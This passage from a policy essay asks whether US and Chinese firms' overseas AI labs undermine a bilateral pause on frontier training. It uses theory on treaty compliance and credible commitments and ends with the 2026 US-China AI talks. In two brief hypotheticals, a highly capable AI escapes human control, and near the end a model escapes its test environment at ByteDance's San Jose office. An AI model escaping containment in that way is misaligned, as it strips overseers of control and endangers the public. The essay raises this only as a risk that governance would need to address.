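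The Chinese text does not mention overseas labs either, and it is less clear that it covers them. Companies signed as specific legal entities registered in China. ByteDance's Seed team has staff in San Jose who may work for a different entity, so Volcano Engine's signature may not bind them unless it is read as covering the whole group. Nobody has had to settle this, because the commitments cannot be enforced in court.

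Signers of both pledges have done some of what they promised. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies then on the Seoul list, including Microsoft, had published a safety framework. None of the three Chinese signers had. The institute behind the Chinese pledge asked companies to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). DeepSeek and other large signers published accounts of their work that July. Companies wrote both these accounts and the Seoul frameworks themselves, and a framework is a plan, so publishing one is weak evidence that a company would stop a profitable model.

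ByteDance went further when it set up its Alignment & Preparedness department, nearly two years after Volcano Engine promised to have a specialised safety team. The department's recruiting includes San Jose, so ByteDance has begun to extend this work to an American site that the pledge does not mention.

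## Whether these labs make a promise of restraint harder to believe

Company pledges would not settle whether the US and Chinese governments could rely on each other to pause. Each government would have to believe that the other could control its own firms. Long before people worried about AI labs, political scientists were studying promises that governments cannot keep.

### Promises that governments cannot keep

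Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a leader in international talks as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, ministries, companies and unions at home whose cooperation the deal needs. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at the domestic table that approves or carries out the deal, whether or not anyone votes. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed.

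Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a government breaks its word because it is unwilling to keep it, and involuntary defection when it is unable to. Around 1970 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, could not keep a promise he had made to President Nixon in a dispute over textiles. In the mid-1980s German officials feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to carry out any promise to cut the US budget deficit, however sincere. Concern for reputation discourages cheating but does little to prevent involuntary defection. Putnam also warns that a government that cheats can claim it was unable to keep its word.

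At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, leaders handled the problem by limiting what they promised. President Carter pledged to lift controls on American oil prices, a step Congress had resisted. American negotiators tried to convince the others that domestic politics limited what Carter could offer, but that he could deliver what he did offer. Carter said afterwards that each leader had been "careful not to promise more than he can deliver". The governments kept almost every pledge.

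*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains why some treaties are harder to keep than others. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so any government can obey a ban on tests in the atmosphere by giving orders to its own officials. A treaty to reduce sulphur dioxide also binds governments, but it aims to change what power stations and drivers do. That takes laws, inspectors and money, and even rich countries often fall short. A pause on AI would be like the sulphur dioxide treaty, because companies train most of the leading models.

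Other research concerns whether a government means what it says. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can show they are serious. They can tie their hands by arranging to be punished later if they back down, usually by their own public. Or they can sink costs by paying for something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats believable.

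These methods do little for a government that cannot act. Its promises are harder to believe, although threats are easier to believe when a government cannot back down.

### The case against the labs

Applied to overseas labs, the theory yields an argument in five steps:

1. A government's promise of restraint is credible only if the government can stop its own firms from doing the restricted work.
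2. A lab that one of those firms runs in the rival's country is partly beyond the government's reach.
3. The people in that lab could do the restricted work.
4. The firm or the host state might have them do it.
5. The other side could not tell that this was happening, or whether the home state had allowed it.

The steps in this argument are not equally strong, but if they all held, each such lab would give Washington or Beijing a reason to doubt the other's promise of restraint, even when the promise was sincere.

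### Does a government have to stop every firm?

Chayes and Chayes think a treaty needs an acceptable overall level of compliance, which can be well short of perfect. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries with the will and the means to control such exports. The non-proliferation treaty survived this failure. Likewise, a country that has promised to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent can fail to control a few power stations and still keep its promise.

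An AI pause might tolerate fewer violations, depending on what the governments feared. If they wanted to slow a race, one small lab's forbidden run would hardly matter, but if they feared that a single very capable system might escape human control, one run could be too many. Scher and colleagues do fear that, but they set their limit at 10^24 FLOP, low enough that a run somewhat above it would probably produce a model no better than those of 2025. A few violations would therefore be tolerable, though fewer as engineers learn to get more from the same compute.

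The demand that a government control its firms also applies at home, where it is a bigger problem. The US government has no clear legal power to order an American company to stop training a model on American soil. A Chinese official who doubts that the United States could stop a company in San Francisco has little reason to worry about Microsoft's 200 researchers in Beijing, since China could stop them itself.

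### The site the other side can close

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that China, which would receive Washington's promise, can send police into Microsoft's Beijing lab, even though the lab is partly beyond Washington's reach. Chinese officials can't inspect Redmond, so of all Microsoft's research, they need the least reassurance about the work in Beijing. American officials are in the same position with ByteDance's San Jose office.

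In the embargo disputes, France wanted the forbidden work to go ahead, but under a pause that both governments had accepted, the host government would have promised to stop such work on its own soil. If Beijing let Microsoft's researchers carry on, it would be breaking that promise, and American officials would have to ask whether it could be trusted to enforce the pause on anyone, including Alibaba.

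The objection is weaker when the two promises are unequal. Suppose the United States accepted a limit of 10^24 FLOP and China accepted one of 10^26. A run of 10^25 FLOP at Microsoft's Beijing lab would be legal under Chinese law, and China would have no duty to stop it. The United States would depend on its power over Microsoft's headquarters, which has the weaknesses that Fruehauf's American owners discovered. China would be unlikely to complain about a breach it had chosen to allow on its own soil, but it could use the breach as an excuse to exceed its own limit.

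Work that crosses borders is also harder to stop. A researcher in Beijing might be improving a program that runs on machines in another country, so closing the office would remove the researcher but not stop the program. The host country could still cut the lab's connection to its parent company, but it could not recall what the researcher had already sent.

### Third countries

Neither party to the promise can send its police into a lab in a third country, as it can into a lab on its own soil. Third-country labs are therefore the larger gap in principle, and most of American firms' overseas labs are of this kind. Heston and Zwetsloot counted 42 AI labs that four American companies ran abroad in 2019, and about 36 of them were in third countries.

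Moving researchers from Beijing to Vancouver makes a pause agreed between the US and Chinese governments harder to enforce, because China could stop their work in Beijing but not in Vancouver.

In practice the gap is narrower than this suggests, because the home state can still give orders through the parent company. Chinese officials have the same view of Microsoft's work in Vancouver as of its work in Redmond.

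What firms could do with the gap also depends on how long a pause lasts. Microsoft's Tokyo lab took seven months to open, so during a six-month pause a firm would have to use sites it already had. A pause lasting years would give it time to build up a lab wherever the rules were loosest. The usual remedy is to bring the host countries into the treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has done with almost every state. Some may be reluctant to restrict AI research because they compete for it. Singapore's Economic Development Board, for example, supported Microsoft's new lab there.

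### What people in the labs could do

A lab could break the strictest of the proposed compute limits without much outside help, but not the loosest. A six-month run of 10^24 FLOP would need 150 to 200 Nvidia H100 chips, which an office of 200 people could plausibly house or rent. A six-month run of 10^26 FLOP would need 15,000 to 20,000 chips, which would cost between about $470 million and $625 million at 2025 prices and fill a data centre that inspectors could find. At 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, a firm would need ten times as many chips.

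Microsoft's limits on computing power in China make a large training run in Beijing even less likely, but a Chinese cloud company could supply chips if the researchers had permission to use them or no longer worked for Microsoft.

Research into training methods is different, because these labs hire people to do this sort of work. Someone who joins a team in San Jose or Beijing could do the restricted research as part of their normal job. The third step of the argument therefore holds for the parts of a treaty that would restrict such research.

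### Who would gain by cheating there

A government that wanted to break a promise of restraint would have better places to do it than a lab in the other country. Washington would have little reason to hide a training run in a Beijing office, where Chinese officials could seize the computers, and China would face the same risk in San Jose. A host state would also gain little by taking over a foreign lab, since Beijing, for example, already has Chinese companies whose work American officials can't see.

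The host might still want the lab so that it could blame the other government. If a forbidden run were discovered at an American-owned lab in Beijing, Chinese officials could say that Washington had failed to control Microsoft. Putnam warned about this kind of misrepresentation, though here one government would be claiming that the other was at fault. The claim would be plausible only if the lab did the work while Microsoft still owned it, and Microsoft would have strong reasons to close the lab's accounts and say so publicly.

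Disobedience by a firm's managers, as alleged in the Dresser case, or by the lab's staff is more likely than a plot by either state. Researchers whose project was going well might want to continue it, perhaps by describing a better training method as safety research, and their employer might not look closely. Such a breach would be small and hard to prove, and it could happen at headquarters as easily as abroad.

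### What the other side could see

American missile defence research in the 1980s shows why sincere restraint may fail to reassure others. The Reagan administration wanted a space-based defence system, but a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union banned testing components of such systems. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and they often depended on design features that outsiders might be unable to observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

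Outsiders also have no record they can use to check whether Microsoft keeps to its limits on its Beijing lab. Chinese officials could at least demand to see the lab's computers, whereas Soviet officials could not demand to inspect American missile tests.

Research into training methods would be even harder to check, because forbidden experiments look much like permitted ones. Treaties also differ in who collects the evidence. Dai, a political scientist who compares treaty regimes, notes that the organisation that checks compliance with the non-proliferation treaty carries out both routine and special inspections. The United States and China have no such body for AI.

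In some cases it would be easier to tell whether a government was unable or unwilling to stop a breach. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, American officials could hardly claim that they had no way to put quick pressure on a company. If a breach happened in Beijing, Chinese officials could check whether Washington ordered Microsoft to cut off the lab in the first days, and whether Microsoft obeyed. If both happened and the work still went on, China would have good evidence that the Americans had tried. China could also end the work itself.

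### Labs as hostages

Under some theories of cooperation, overseas labs could make promises easier to believe. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the ancients exchanged hostages to make agreements safer. Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Companies that trade with each other often make irreversible investments that are worth much less outside the relationship. When both would lose something if the relationship ended, each can trust the other more.

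Microsoft's lab in China and ByteDance's in the United States could serve as hostages. If Washington broke a pause, Beijing could close Microsoft's lab, and if Beijing broke it, Washington could close ByteDance's. Even a modest hostage might help. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that "reducible costs", which a party pays in advance and can partly recover by keeping its word, can make a commitment more credible even when they are low. An overseas lab resembles such a cost, at least if the host state would let it prosper as long as the home state kept its word.

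However, the threat of losing a lab is probably too weak to deter cheating by itself. It would do so only if the value of the lab, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, were more than the government expected to gain by cheating. Microsoft invested about $1 billion in research and development in China in the decade to 2018, which can serve as a rough value for a lab. If the chance of getting caught is one half, the threat deters only a government that expects to gain less than $500 million. Either government would surely value a secret lead in AI at far more than that.

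H is probably smaller than $1 billion, because Microsoft and its shareholders would bear the loss, while the US government would decide whether to cheat. Beijing can't deter politicians such as Senator Hawley by threatening to close the lab, because they already want it closed.

The lab would also be a poor hostage because Beijing could gain by closing it. Williamson illustrates the problem with a king who loves two daughters equally and has to hand one over. The king should send the plainer one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. Chinese employers would be glad to have Microsoft's researchers, so if Beijing closed the lab, most of the staff could move to Chinese universities and companies.

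Firms can also undo their investments in these labs, as Baidu's retreat from Silicon Valley and IBM's from China showed. A firm that expected trouble could withdraw its best people early, before the host state could use the lab as a hostage. Host states act against foreign firms for unrelated reasons too. Congress, for instance, passed its TikTok law when no AI agreement was at issue. If a firm may lose its property whether or not its government keeps a promise, the property gives the government no extra reason to keep that promise.

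### Labs as sources of information

Schelling added that the ancients sometimes exchanged spies so that each side would have authentic information about the other. This comparison suits overseas labs better than the one with hostages, because the people in them know how their company works and some of that knowledge reaches the country where they live.

If Beijing ordered ByteDance to stop training new models, staff in San Jose who work on those models with colleagues in China would receive the order too, or find that their shared projects had stopped. American officials could probably learn within days that the order was real. They could also learn something from the absence of an order. ByteDance could remove the California staff from the forbidden project beforehand, but taking people off a leading model just before a pause would look suspicious.

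Microsoft's network in China could also make a promise of restraint easier to believe. According to Calcalist, former members of its research lab there include senior executives at the AI companies SenseTime and DeepSeek. Former colleagues talk to each other, and a training run that occupied thousands of chips would be difficult to hide from everyone in the field. Rumours of such a run would not prove a breach, but they could give Washington a reason to ask about it through the formal channel.

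Shared safety work may be the most useful thing the labs could offer. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. If the two governments wanted common tests for dangerous AI abilities, the safety researchers whom ByteDance is recruiting for San Jose could help them agree on what a test result means, since honest testers can disagree about that.

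### Pressure and spying

The Chinese and American governments can both put pressure on the people who could supply this information. Because of China's intelligence law, a Chinese researcher in San Jose with parents in Shanghai may not feel free to describe a secret project to an American official. Foreign staff in California also need permission to live and work there, which gives the American government leverage over them. Either government could therefore dismiss a statement that suited the other by saying it was made under threat.

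The risk of spying makes it harder to use these labs to check that a pause is being kept. In 2023, American officials worried that Chinese agents might infiltrate Microsoft's Beijing lab. The contacts that worried them are the same ones that might reassure Washington during a pause. A researcher who tells a foreign government about the employer's unreleased models may be helping to verify a treaty or stealing secrets, and the employer may see no difference. Firms protect themselves by keeping sensitive work away from overseas staff, as Microsoft did with GPT-4, which leaves those staff with less to report.

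Suspicion can also arise without an overseas lab. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry had called the accusation a smear. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had been compromised. Trump and Xi still met, but an overseas lab whose staff have contacts in both countries would be an easy target for the next accusation.

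An inspector both governments had agreed on would be a better source than any of these people, since both would know what the inspector was there to see. Without inspectors, the labs provide some information that neither side would otherwise have, and that information is probably worth more than the labs' value as hostages.

### Whose promise suffers more

Overseas labs probably make an American promise of restraint a little harder to believe than a Chinese one, mainly because American companies have long run many AI labs in third countries, while the clearest Chinese example is ByteDance's team in Singapore. Some of ByteDance's staff in California have worked closer to a frontier model than Microsoft's researchers in Beijing have, but the United States could stop the California staff if China failed to.

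The larger differences between the Chinese and American promises have little to do with overseas labs. Chinese officials often get companies to cooperate simply by talking to them, so Americans would expect Beijing to be able to stop ByteDance. That expectation would make China's promise easier to believe before an agreement, but after a breach, few people in Washington would accept that Beijing had tried and failed. If an American company were responsible for a breach, the US government's claim that it couldn't stop the company would be easier to believe, but for the same reason its promise would be harder to believe at the start.

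Putnam cautions against assuming that only democracies face domestic obstacles to international agreements. In 1930 Japan's unelected military had a special say over whether the country could accept the London naval treaty. A Chinese ministry or provincial government with a stake in a large data centre might similarly obstruct a pause that Xi had accepted. Outsiders would struggle to see this, so they might be quick to call it cheating.

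American promises also have to outlast changes of government. The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

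### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi revived the official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Expectations for the opening round were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

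Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the proposal with Trump's public statements. Trump told the United Nations that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the day of the summit with Xi he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

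Xi was more open to joint action. In the Chinese account of the Washington summit, he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Both governments then announced the regular dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words, which appear side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

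Before the November summit in Shenzhen, officials discussed making cooperation on AI one of its results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. This is the closest the talks have come to a duty to test, but an exchange of practices does not oblige either government to require anything of its companies.

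Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, by contrast, called for the two countries to address AI's security risks. The understanding that humans should take part in military decisions was more specific than the guardrails.

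Overseas labs do not appear to have come up in the dialogue between the two governments. The governments did not mention them when they announced it, and neither did Bessent in the plans reported by The Straits Times. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also leaves them off its list of specific issues that the governments still have to address: who takes part, how to treat open-source models, China's access to American models, chip export controls and wider international cooperation. This is understandable, because neither government has yet accepted a limit that such a lab could break.

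The subject of these labs may come up sooner through the incident channel than through a pause. If a model escaped its test environment at ByteDance's San Jose office, the incident would have happened in the United States but at a Chinese company. The September announcements do not settle which government would have to tell the other. Trump and Xi could discuss that at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng expects them to meet for the fourth time this year.
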